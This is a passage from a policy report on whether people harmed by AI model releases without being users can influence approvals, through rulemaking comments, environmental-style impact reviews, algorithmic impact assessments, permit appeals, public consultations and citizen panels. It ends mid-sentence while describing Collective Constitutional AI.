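Organisations that lack expertise often submit large numbers of comments instead. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns, in which a group's supporters send identical or nearly identical messages, on EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2016. The EPA responded to the vast majority of the campaigns, but its rules showed little consistency with what they asked for. Its rules often departed from what other commenters wanted as well. The average campaign comment had 223 words, according to Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*.

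The number of comments can sometimes matter. In the concluding chapter of a study of pressure campaigns, Judge-Lord found that agencies were more likely to discuss the fair distribution of harms when more commenters raised it. Non-users would often have this kind of concern. But the evidence is mostly about what agencies discuss, and discussing fairness in a rule's preamble doesn't oblige a developer to do anything.

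#### Why one argument can beat thousands of signatures

The law explains much of this pattern. If a comment shows that a proposed test misses a common kind of fraud, the agency must fix the test or explain why it won't, or risk losing in court. Ten thousand copies of the same comment give the agency nothing more to answer. Congress usually doesn't tell agencies to weigh a rule's popularity, so dropping a rule merely because most commenters disliked it would be legally risky.

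*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows that a single objection can halt a rule. The EPA had proposed an air-pollution plan for 23 states, and legal disputes later removed about half of them. Industry commenters had objected that the plan might no longer be cost-effective if it covered fewer states. The Supreme Court halted the plan because the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. The four dissenting justices found only one comment in a huge file that raised the point, and it was ambiguous. Levin treats the case as a warning about how aggressively courts should enforce the duty to answer comments, and it is also why agency lawyers read technical comments so carefully.

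Officials also need information they don't have. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A detailed comment may even supply the wording to fix a proposed rule.

Ordinary people rarely write this way. In the data that Spangher and colleagues collected, 63% of industry comments were mainly about economic costs and benefits, and 67% of law firms' comments were mainly about legal issues. Individuals wrote about a wider range of subjects, including the environment, health and fairness, though nearly one in ten of their comments was technical. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on federal AI policy and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, relative to the length of their comments. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study didn't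 measure whether agencies acted on the comments, but it suggests that groups speaking for non-users could write the kind of comment that agencies have to take seriously.

### The Florida mosquitoes

The permit that the EPA granted to Oxitec, a biotechnology company, in 2020 is a useful test because it affected more people than its customers. Oxitec had asked to release genetically engineered *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, a species that spreads dengue and Zika. The released males don't bite, and they pass on a gene that kills their female offspring as larvae. The EPA described a plan to test them for 24 months on up to 6,600 acres in Monroe County, Florida, which includes the Florida Keys, and Harris County, Texas. Residents would live among the insects whether or not they wanted them.

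An experimental permit is a licence, so section 553 gave nobody a right to comment. The EPA's own pesticide regulations did, because the agency had found that the tests might be of "regional or national significance". It published a notice in September 2019 and took comments for 30 days. EPA's *Response to Comments to the Notice of Receipt of an Application* gives the count:

| Submissions | Number |
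|---|---|
| Signatures on one comment from Friends of the Earth, an environmental group | 25,577 |
| Copies of one campaign message | 5,310 |
| Other comments against, posted online | 287 |
| **Total against** | **31,174** |
| In favour | 56 |

Of the 31,235 comments the EPA received, 99.8% were against the permit. The total exaggerates how many separate arguments the agency received. Among the individually posted comments that took a side, 287 were against and 56 in favour, or about five to one. Many of the people counted as opponents wanted the EPA to wait for more information rather than refuse the permit permanently. The count also doesn't show how many of the Friends of the Earth signatories lived near the test sites.

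The EPA replied by subject in a document of more than 130 pages. Under one heading, it addressed tetracycline, a common antibiotic that stops the lethal gene from working if larvae encounter it. Commenters had asked whether the environment contained enough for females to survive. The EPA gave about nine pages to whether the releases could spread antibiotic resistance, seven to ethical objections, and five to the demand for a full environmental impact statement. It said many comments gave an opinion with too little information for it to answer. On 1 May 2020, the EPA announced that it had granted the permit. In March 2022 it extended the tests, again after taking comments.

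The EPA responded to the opponents but didn't make the decision they wanted. This doesn't prove that it ignored them, because it had to decide whether the application met the legal standard, and most of the 31,174 submissions added nothing on that question. If a model release drew a million signatures, the result would probably be similar.

The residents' complaint about information was stronger. At a webinar, someone asked why the EPA had posted twelve documents on its website only after the approval, according to questions and answers later published by the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District (FKMCD). The regulation requires the notice to cover little more than the active ingredients, the quantity, and where and how the company will use the product. In a rulemaking, the EPA would have had to disclose the important data behind its proposal beforehand. A right to comment on individual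 models would need a similar disclosure duty, or commenters would be guessing about test results that only the agency and the developer had seen.

### A comment that requires an answer

Courts commonly ask whether a comment is relevant to the rule and would require changing the rule if the agency agreed. An agency can ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document. Courts don't always agree on how specific a comment has to be. The New York Land Conservancy warned the US Treasury that a tax rule might discourage people from giving up development rights over their land. One federal appeals court held that the Treasury had answered too briefly. Another held that it didn't need to answer, because the comment had "left Treasury to guess" how the concern related to the rule.

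Suppose a new AI agency proposes that an image model passes if it refuses 99% of direct requests to undress a real person in a photograph. A survivor of image abuse writes that such pictures ruined her life and that the government should ban them. The agency could thank her and do nothing more. Her comment would be much harder to ignore if it addressed the proposed test, explaining that her abuser never made a direct request but made a series of small edits that each looked harmless. She could attach the sequence, or a support organisation's record of similar cases, and ask the agency to test series of requests as well as single ones. Because accepting her point would require changing the test, the agency would have to respond to it. An organisation could file the comment for her to keep her name out of the public file.

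A translator has a harder task, because her lost income would be irrelevant under a law limited to catastrophic risks. If the agency justifies quick approvals partly by the money employers will save, she may still be able to object that it counted those savings but not the lost earnings of the people who used to do the work. To avoid sounding speculative, she would need figures, such as a professional association's survey of rates and hours before and after an earlier model came out, and some reason to think the model caused the change. She should also request a specific change to the rule, such as requiring developers to give professional bodies their test results before release.

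The agency could still turn both of them down, and its rule would stand if it gave a sound reason. It might reply that testing long series of requests costs too much, or that the translator's clients gain what she loses.

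## Would an impact review modelled on environmental law serve them better?

An impact review is a written study of an action's likely effects and of the alternatives, which an agency must finish before it decides. It should prevent what happened with the Florida mosquito permit, when some of the supporting documents went online only after the EPA had approved it. An impact review also deals with one decision at a time, such as whether to approve a dam or a pipeline, so in that respect it suits a model release better than rulemaking does.

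The original is the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, known as NEPA. By 2011, 191 countries had similar rules or had joined an international agreement on such reviews, as Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019) note in *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?*

### From a federal action to a lawsuit

NEPA applies when a federal agency carries out a project, pays for it or has to approve it. Many routine actions need no study, because the agency has classed them as a type that normally has no significant effect (a "categorical exclusion"). If the agency doesn't know how serious the effects will be, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. An action with significant effects needs a full environmental impact statement. Until 2025, the process usually went like this:

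1. The agency gives notice that it will write a statement.
2. In a stage called scoping, it asks the public and other agencies which effects and alternatives it should study.
3. It publishes a draft that compares the effects of several options, including doing nothing.
4. Anyone may comment on the draft, typically for 45 days.
5. The agency publishes a final statement, with answers to the substantive comments.
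6. After a further wait, typically 30 days, it publishes its decision, the reasons for it and any steps it will take to reduce the harm.
7. Opponents who have standing can sue on the ground that the study was inadequate.

NEPA requires an agency to study the harm a project would do but doesn't require it to avoid that harm. An agency can report in its impact statement that a dam will destroy a fishery and still approve the dam. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the law "purely procedural" in a 2025 decision, Howe reports in *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*. If opponents win in court, the agency usually has to improve the study and can then make the same decision again. The approval may stay in force in the meantime, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

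The comparison of alternatives is probably the part of environmental review that would help affected non-users most. Anthropic explained some of its reasoning about Fable 5's filters afterwards. An impact statement would have required the company to set out the options beforehand and show who would be worse off under each, including people who would never use the model.

### What counts as an effect

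NEPA doesn't apply to model releases today, because AI companies are not federal agencies and the White House denies that it gives permission for the releases. Even if Congress required federal approval, most of the harm to non-users would still fall outside the act because of how the Supreme Court reads the word "environmental".

The main case is *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was shut down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then had to decide whether the undamaged reactor could restart. A group of local residents argued that a restart would cause them severe psychological harm, and that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the NRC to study that harm. They described anxiety, skin rashes and aggravated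 ulcers.

All nine justices ruled against the residents. Justice William Rehnquist accepted that NEPA covers effects on health, including mental health, and didn't deny that the residents might suffer as they feared. But the act requires a "reasonably close causal relationship" between the harm and a change in the physical environment. A restart would produce warm water, fog and low-level radiation, all of which the NRC had studied. The residents' distress would come from the risk of an accident, and Rehnquist held that a risk is not an effect on the physical environment.

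The severity of the harm made no difference. Rehnquist imagined a health department whose strict new rules forced hospitals to close. Patients might die as a result, but the department wouldn't have to write an impact statement about those deaths, because a change in the physical environment wouldn't have caused them.

The ruling doesn't let an agency ignore a possible disaster merely because it hasn't happened yet. In a footnote, Rehnquist distinguished the fear of an accident from the damage an accident would do, and the NRC had studied that damage too.

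Even on that narrower reading, NEPA would do little for the three groups of non-users:

- **Targets of misuse.** A sexualised image of a real person harms her without changing any land, air or water. Her distress is a response to something that has happened, unlike the fear at Three Mile Island, but the imaginary hospital patients suffered real harm as well. Rehnquist also cited cases in which lower courts had held that the risk of crime from a new jail or housing project was not an environmental effect.
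- **Owners of breached systems.** Stolen files don't change the physical environment either. If an agent broke into a waterworks and polluted a river, the pollution would be an environmental effect, but an agency could call the attack too remote to study. Appeals courts already disagree about that argument when the attackers are terrorists and the target is a nuclear site.
- **Workers.** NEPA regulations from 1978 stated that economic or social effects do not by themselves require an impact statement. In *Breckinridge v. Rumsfeld* (1976), a federal appeals court refused to apply the act to the army's plan to move jobs away from a depot in Kentucky. Translators who lost work to a model would be in much the same position.

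The 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* adds a second obstacle. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil, and the federal board that approved it had published an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Opponents said the board should also have closely examined the drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The D.C. Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that the board didn't have to study projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choice of where to end its review.

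The case matters for AI because nearly all the harm from a released model occurs downstream, when a user, a criminal or an employer does something with it. An agency could leave the effects of those people's actions out of its review, as the board did with the refineries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by the other two Democratic appointees, reached the same result on narrower grounds, which are more useful to anyone drafting a law. In her view, the board could leave out the oil industry's effects because it had no power to reject a railway over what other people did with the cargo. That reasoning would not excuse an agency that Congress had authorised to refuse a release because of foreseeable misuse.

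So Congress would need a new statute with its own definition of "effect", one that includes foreseeable harm other people do with the model and specifies which kinds of harm count. A law that covered every bad consequence would be unmanageable, as Rehnquist pointed out about the broadest reading of NEPA. He also worried that agencies couldn't separate real psychological damage from strong dislike of a policy. That is a fair reason to leave out general anxiety about AI, but not the distress of a woman who finds a fake nude of herself online.

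Congress would also have to choose a baseline. An impact statement compares a project with doing nothing, but if a developer doesn't release a model, its competitors' models are still there. A developer could truthfully write that its image model adds little to what five others can do, and so could the next ten developers. NEPA reviews used to address this by studying cumulative effects, the combined result of many actions that each do little harm. In February 2026, the Interior Department dropped its requirement to study them, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

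### Do comments change the statement?

Ulibarri and colleagues examined whether agencies rewrite their statements after hearing from the public. Of 47 Californian water and energy projects with a final statement issued between 2012 and 2017, they found the draft, the comments and the final version for 27. They then trained a neural network to sort sentences into seven subjects, such as water, habitat and climate change. If agencies had acted on the comments, the final statements should have given a larger share of their text than the drafts did to the subjects that commenters raised.

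Comments on draft environmental impact statements often stressed different subjects from the drafts, but the mix of subjects changed little in the final statements, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The median statement grew from 475 pages to 520.

The method can miss important changes. An agency could reverse its conclusion about an endangered fish in the same number of words, though the researchers saw no clear reversals in the cases they read themselves. Agencies may also have dealt with the main objections during scoping, before they wrote the draft. A sample of 27 could also hide a modest effect. If a refuge worker persuaded an AI regulator to test a series of small edits as well as single requests, the change might take three sentences in a 500-page statement. The study is decent evidence that comments don't shift the focus of a statement, but weak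 evidence that they achieve nothing.

Other research that Ulibarri and colleagues cite is not much more encouraging. Eckerd (2014) found that agencies gave more than half of comments only minimal acknowledgement, and that organised groups were more likely than individual residents to get a substantive reply. Hansen and colleagues (2013) found that the impact statement had little influence on agencies' final decisions, but the working group formed to prepare it had some. If that holds more widely, affected people would have more influence by joining the group that writes the statement than by commenting on it.

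Timing may explain part of this. In the Californian files, an agency would often consider ten or more alternatives during scoping and keep only a few for the draft, and by then only one or two were realistic options. *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements* recommends involving citizens earlier, because many feel shut out of the existing process.

The closest equivalent to scoping for a frontier model is the developer's choice of what to test, which it makes well before release. A translators' association that wanted Anthropic to measure likely job losses from Fable 5.1 would have had to ask before testing began. Once the system card came out, the association could only complain that Anthropic had left job losses out.

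### The contraction since 2025

Much of the procedure in the seven steps came from regulations by the Council on Environmental Quality, a small office that advises the president, not from the act itself. The council had relied on an executive order that President Carter signed in 1977. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and a month later the council withdrew all its NEPA regulations through an interim final rule.

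The Council on Environmental Quality then invited comments. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports about 108,385 submissions, of which about 90,123 were form letters and only about 457 were unique. The council made the withdrawal final in January 2026 without changing the rule's text. It had concluded that it lacked the legal power to bind other agencies once the executive order was gone, which comments could not change.

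Each agency now follows its own procedures. Six departments and the federal energy regulator published new ones in July 2025, and several replaced binding regulations with guidance. These procedures generally limit opportunities for public comment and make publishing a draft statement optional, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. The Interior Department later rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations and put its policies in a handbook.

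Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to require that an agency's opening notice ask the public about alternatives and effects. That gives people a say at the start, when the Californian evidence suggests it would do the most good. But if the agency never publishes a draft, people have to comment on effects it hasn't yet described and can't check its analysis before it decides.

In June 2026 the EPA proposed deadlines, page limits and wider use of categorical exclusions for its own reviews. Johansson (2026) found no sign that the proposal was final by 26 November (*Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses*). The Department of Homeland Security published draft NEPA procedures on 18 November and expects to use exclusions more often (Greene, 2026, *DHS NEPA Procedures*).

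On 3 December, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which CBS News describes as the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades (*Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*). The act cuts the time for suing over energy projects from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Farber (2026) had already judged in *What's Left of NEPA?* that three years of changes had dramatically weakened the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

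The case for cutting back environmental reviews has some merit. Kavanaugh wrote that opponents of projects had turned a modest requirement into a tool for stopping them, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the environment, and that agencies afraid of lawsuits wrote ever longer statements. But how long reviews take is a separate question from who gets a say in them, and a law could require shorter statements while still having agencies publish the drafts.

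An AI law could also avoid NEPA's weakest point. The public's chance to read and criticise a draft impact statement rested largely on regulations issued under an executive order, so a president could remove it without Congress. To make that chance last, Congress would have to write the right to see the draft into the statute.

### Impact assessments for algorithms

Scholars have been adapting NEPA to computer systems for more than a decade. In *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015), the law professor Michael Froomkin compared surveillance to pollution because it harms passers-by who never agreed to it. He proposed that organisations publish a "privacy impact notice" before starting a large surveillance project, public or private. People who walk past a camera, like the people this report concerns, are affected by a technology they do not use. Andrew Selbst, another law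 professor, proposed in 2017 that police forces publish "algorithmic impact statements" before using software that predicts crime.

The best-known version came from the AI Now Institute, a research group then based at New York University. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) describes a process for public agencies that use automated systems to make decisions about people. An agency would review a system before acquiring it, disclose what it was and take public comments. People would then have a period to bring legal challenges if the agency had failed to deal with the problems they raised. The agency would later have to renew the assessment.

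The challenge period gives the comments some force, and renewal suits software that changes after people start using it. Washington State's facial recognition law, with its published report and community meetings, is similar. But both depend on a public agency that can refuse to buy a system, and the release of a frontier model involves no such buyer. Reisman and colleagues also list trade secrecy as a challenge, and it would be a bigger one for a developer whose most valuable asset is the model under review.

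*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) argues that a law requiring assessments has to depend on private companies' cooperation, because only the company knows its system well enough to assess it. But a company that wants to make money and avoid lawsuits has reason to write as little as possible about the harm it foresees. Selbst therefore doubted that assessments would prevent much harm in the short term. He was more hopeful that the documentation, even if imperfect, would teach lawmakers how companies make these decisions. On that view, an assessment would do little for the first people a model harms, but might do more for people affected by later models.

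Canada put a version of this into practice in 2019 with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires federal departments to complete an assessment before using software to make or support decisions about people. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the assessment as a checklist. Officials answer a set of questions, and their score places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels require more safeguards, such as outside review and a human decision-maker. The department must publish the result. The questions cover consultation, but the department doesn't have to hold a comment period, so the people affected can usually read the assessment only after it is complete. The directive doesn't cover releases by private companies.

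The US Congress passed neither the 2019 nor the 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The 2019 version would have required private companies with high revenue or data on many people to consult outside experts and auditors "if reasonably possible", but would have let them keep their impact assessments secret. The 2022 version was much better for non-users because it would have required companies to record the recommendations they rejected.

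In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed an assessment for developers who wanted access to a planned store of National Health Service medical images. The developer would write a draft and discuss it with patients and members of the public. A committee would read the revised version before deciding on access. This design avoids part of Selbst's problem, since a developer who wrote a lazy assessment might not get the data. In its report, the institute explained how the process should work but didn't measure whether it changed any product.

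Companies have also commissioned assessments voluntarily, with different results. Facebook published one on Myanmar in 2018, after people had used the platform to incite violence against the Rohingya minority, and acknowledged that it hadn't done enough to prevent this. Google commissioned one before releasing a tool that recognises celebrities in video, then limited the tool to approved customers and let celebrities opt out. That review protected people who were not Google's customers for the tool but whose faces it would recognise. It was an unusually easy case, however, because the tool had one function, Google had a list of the people it could identify, and those people were famous enough that a company would respond to their lawyers.

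These examples show that an assessment can change the terms of a release when the purpose is narrow and the company is willing. There is little evidence on whether public comments on an algorithmic assessment have changed a system, and none of the schemes above dealt with a general-purpose frontier model.

### The neighbours of a data centre

People who live near the data centres that train and run AI models already have some of the rights that other non-users lack. A company that wants to burn gas to power one usually needs an air permit from a state or local agency, and the neighbours can comment and appeal.

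xAI, the developer of Grok, built a data centre called Colossus in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. It asked the Shelby County Health Department for a permit to run 15 permanent gas turbines. The department received more than 1,000 public comments, as Hardiman (2025) reported in *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit*, and granted the permit in July 2025. Two weeks later, lawyers for the NAACP and a local environmental group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed to the county's Air Pollution Control Board.

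The board heard the appeal on 15 December. The hearing lasted seven hours and hundreds of people attended, according to the Tri-State Defender. The board upheld xAI's permit by six votes to one. However, members were sceptical of gas turbines and a change of policy might follow, according to The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI’s air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical* (2025).

The appeal also came late. More than 30 temporary turbines had already powered the site under a 364-day exemption, and the NAACP (2025) also challenged how the department handled those. The neighbours had breathed the exhaust before anyone heard their objections to the permanent turbines. A review that began only at a model's release would likewise come too late for harm done during testing, such as the Medicare breach.

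xAI then planned a second site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, with 41 turbines. The state granted a permit on 10 March 2026. Opponents had asked it to move the public hearing, which took place on an election day and nearly three hours away from the people affected, according to the NAACP (2026). That account comes from one side of the dispute, but if the distance is right, many residents had a right to speak that they couldn't practically use. Three groups appealed in April.

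The neighbours in Memphis got a public file, a right of appeal and a long hearing, but they lost. About two weeks after that hearing, Grok began producing sexualised images of women and children in large numbers. No law required xAI to get a permit for the feature, so the people in those images had no hearing to attend.

The difference is partly geographic. An official can draw a circle around a turbine and tell the people inside it about a hearing. Air pollution law, unlike NEPA, also limits what a company may emit. An opponent can argue that a permit would break a limit, and a board that agrees can revoke the permit. No equivalent limit exists for a model that edits photographs, so even a woman with a right to a hearing would have no agreed standard to hold the developer to.

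## What have public consultations and citizen panels on AI achieved?

A government can ask people what they think about AI even when it isn't deciding on a permit or writing a rule. In a public consultation, it invites anyone to comment on a policy or plan, and it usually has no legal duty to respond. For a citizen panel, the organiser chooses participants by lot or quota so that they resemble the population, briefs them and lets them deliberate. To take part in either, people don't need legal standing or have to show that a harm is "environmental". Governments and AI companies have used both since 2023, along with surveys of selected samples.

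### Three consultations with few replies

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They chose these countries partly because their governments had published comments.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models with downloadable weights | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
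| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Replies | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of the 447 published replies) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) |
| What officials did next | Published a response linking some concerns to measures | Published a report that didn't show how comments had influenced it | Published the final roadmap six days after comments closed |

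The American consultation came closest to addressing release. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked about the risks and benefits of letting anyone download a powerful model. It announced the consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register. Most respondents answered only a few of its nine questions and 52 sub-questions. A third of the individuals who responded were anonymous, and these commenters strongly favoured open models.

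In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for now, which is roughly what the anonymous commenters wanted. Aaronson and Moreno still classify the agency as unresponsive because it never explained what difference the comments made. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the commenters persuaded NTIA or whether it already agreed with them.

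In Colombia, the science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened and didn't attach it to the call for comments. One respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. The ministry told researchers that it had analysed the replies carefully and incorporated relevant contributions, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content.

Australia made more effort. Besides taking written comments, it held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, and it set up a temporary expert group after people asked for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed policy in response to comments, which seems harsh on Australia given their own account of the expert group. They also criticise all three for hearing from less than 1% of the population, but in the United States that would be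 more than three million people, which practically no consultation could achieve. More worrying for non-users, they found that officials made little effort to reach people who don't already follow AI policy.

They make eight recommendations. Governments should:

- support AI literacy
- maintain and monitor channels for public comment
- advertise consultations widely
- hold regular online town halls
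- try newer methods, such as policy hackathons
- make sure under-represented groups take part
- respond to what people say
- do more to ensure that citizens have an opportunity to comment

The last recommendation mostly restates the others. Better advertising could have brought more image-abuse victims or translators into the NTIA consultation. But only the seventh recommendation concerns what officials do with the comments they receive, and a government could promise to respond without creating a duty to do so.

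### Britain drops its preferred option

The UK's consultation on copyright drew far more people, and many were non-users with a specific complaint. Developers train models on books, music and pictures, and the resulting models can then compete with the people who made them. From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the government asked whether to change the law. It received 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through its online survey. In the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials reported how the online respondents had divided:

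| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Let developers use works unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Let developers use works, with no opt-out | 0.5% |

More than 3,000 of the responses were based on templates circulated by campaigners. Even if 3,000 of these came through the online survey and all supported licensing, support would still be about 83% without them, so the templates don't explain the result. Self-selection explains much more of it, because most respondents came from the creative industries. Most of those from technology companies preferred one of the two exceptions. The 88% support for licensing is a good measure of what creators who answered wanted, but it is weak evidence of British opinion as a whole.

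The UK government promised that a person would read every response to its consultation on copyright and AI without using AI, and about 80 officials read them. In March 2026, the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option. *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the "strong views" in the consultation as one reason, alongside gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in AI. Parliament had also fought over copyright while the consultation was open, and some AI companies disliked the opt-out because other countries were more permissive. The responses probably helped to stop the proposal, but other powerful groups also opposed it.

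However, creators didn't get the licensing law they wanted. The government decided not to reform copyright until it was confident that reform would work, so the law stays as it was for now, which is the option 7% had chosen. The government also proposed to explore protection against digital replicas (AI copies of a person's face or voice), possibly through a new legal right. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a further consultation on this was due in summer 2026. Replicas are a concern for anyone with a photograph online, and the issue was on the agenda partly because performers are well organised.

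### The American action plan

In February 2025, the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. It had received 10,068 responses by 15 March, according to NITRD, the federal computing research programme that posted them. The White House (2025) called the "huge volume" of comments evidence of Americans' deep interest in AI.

About 755 responses came from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals. *AI in every home*, an analysis from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found that nearly all the individuals were worried about copyright infringement in AI training. Many organisations shared that worry. Respondents also commonly asked for a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

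The plan came out on 23 July and contained none of the three. It did include investment in AI education, data centres, the power grid and cooperation between government and business, all of which many organisations had requested. It also went further than most commenters on some subjects, such as "woke AI" and discouraging states from regulating. In his speech launching the plan, President Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation.

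A match between a comment and the plan doesn't prove influence. The administration had already committed to American dominance in AI, so companies that asked for data centres were asking for something it wanted anyway. The plan's omission of copyright is better evidence of how much influence the comments had. Over 9,000 people raised the issue, almost unanimously according to the IAPP, but the plan didn't mention it even as a proposal the White House had rejected. An agency that ignored a significant comment on a proposed rule would risk losing in court, but there is no such risk in ignoring responses to a request for information.

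How analysts sort comments also affects whose views are counted. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to classify the responses. They found that, broadly, the technology industry wanted light regulation, while civil society wanted accountability and protection from harm. They first discarded 485 responses, almost 5%, as lacking meaningful policy input, including one saying that AI has no place in America's future. Such comments offer nothing to classify beyond opposition, which is a practical reason to exclude them. But opposing a technology's release is a view about release, and a summary built this way would omit it.

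### Canada lets AI read the replies

Canada consulted the public on a new AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organisations gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, according to *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry. Their requests included investment in Canadian companies, independent audits, penalties for breaking AI rules, and protection for creators and workers.

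Most of the 26 consultation questions were about how Canada could build, sell or adopt more AI, and few invited people to describe harm. The question most relevant to release was which rules would ensure that AI products were "trustworthy and responsibly deployed". Only four of the 3,146 respondents who answered a question about their age were under 18, although children were among the people in Grok's sexualised images.

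ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to clean the answers and sort them into themes. Staff checked samples of the work at several stages and required at least 90% of answers to be in the right category. If the true rate was exactly 90%, about 6,500 answers were in the wrong category. ISED also took parts of the public summary directly from the models' output. It estimated that using the models this way saved months.

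Sorting responses by theme works better for common opinions than for rare evidence. If a refuge worker explained how a stalker uses a chatbot to get into his former partner's account, a model might correctly file her answer under "privacy" but lose the detail that made it useful. ISED took outside advice on searching for "meaningful minority opinions", but the published summary contains no individual testimony of this kind.

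The summary also gave almost no numbers for how many people held each view. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the technology news site BetaKit searched the replies for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. This is a crude measure, because someone who writes "privacy" may be worried about it or praising Canada's record, and people often repeat words from the question. Still, the results suggest that concern about harm was about as common as enthusiasm for growth.

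Two law professors thought the summary had softened what people told the government. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared it with 32 reports by the government's expert task force and found that it presented sharp disagreements about regulation as agreement that trust matters. He also used AI tools to summarise the reports, so he was partly comparing one AI summary with another. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, read the government's summary more closely. She noted that its account of the public's answers includes calls for "meaningful regulation" and strict penalties, while its conclusions stress regulatory clarity, certification, audits and AI literacy. She slightly overstated the contrast, because the conclusions also mention strict liability laws in a passage on security. Otherwise her reading is right, and the conclusions understate the demand for binding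 rules.

ISED published the underlying answers as well as the summary, which let BetaKit check them. Scassa credits the department for this. A government that uses AI to read comments should publish at least the comments and the summary.

Some of the people most likely to speak for non-users stayed out of Canada's consultation. More than 150 individuals and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a fairer task force and a less slanted survey, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. The signatories announced a boycott, and several set up a rival "People's Consultation on AI", which took submissions until 15 March 2026. The boycott drew attention to the survey's flaws, but it also kept critics' answers out of the dataset that ISED processed with its models.

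The strategy followed on 4 June 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) promises stronger protection against deepfakes, an online safety regime that covers chatbots, and greater ability for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to evaluate models transparently. It also sets a target of raising AI adoption from about 12% to 60% by 2034. The strategy itself, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, states that it reflects the voices of those who took part.

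That is partly true of people whose images are misused, who were promised new protection. But ministers had other reasons to act. They had met OpenAI after learning that the company had flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who committed a mass shooting in British Columbia. Workers seem to have got less. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported that the opposition Conservatives and independent experts found the strategy "very short on details".

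### Choosing the participants

Everyone who took part in these consultations had heard about them and had time to reply. Organisers of citizen panels try to avoid this by inviting people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. Most people ignore the invitations, so those who accept may still differ from the population in ways that this matching doesn't account for, such as being more interested in politics.

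Taiwan's digital ministry held a citizen panel in March 2024 on online scam advertisements that used deepfakes of well-known people. It sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 people then deliberated online in small groups. They supported measures such as verifying who had paid for an advertisement and making platforms share liability for victims' losses. An anti-fraud law with similar duties passed that July. Officials already wanted to act, so the panel may not have changed the outcome, but it gave them evidence that ordinary people would accept strong rules that the platforms opposed.

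The Taiwanese case is encouraging for non-users because the people who lost money to fake advertisements were not customers of the AI models that made them. But fraud was an easier subject than a model release, because almost nobody would defend it, the harm was familiar and already happening, and the remedy was a duty on a few large platforms.

### Turning votes into training principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which brought public opinion into a model's training. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of written principles. During training, a model compares two possible answers to a request and picks the one that better fits a principle. A second model learns from many of these choices how to score answers, and the main model learns to give answers that score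 well.

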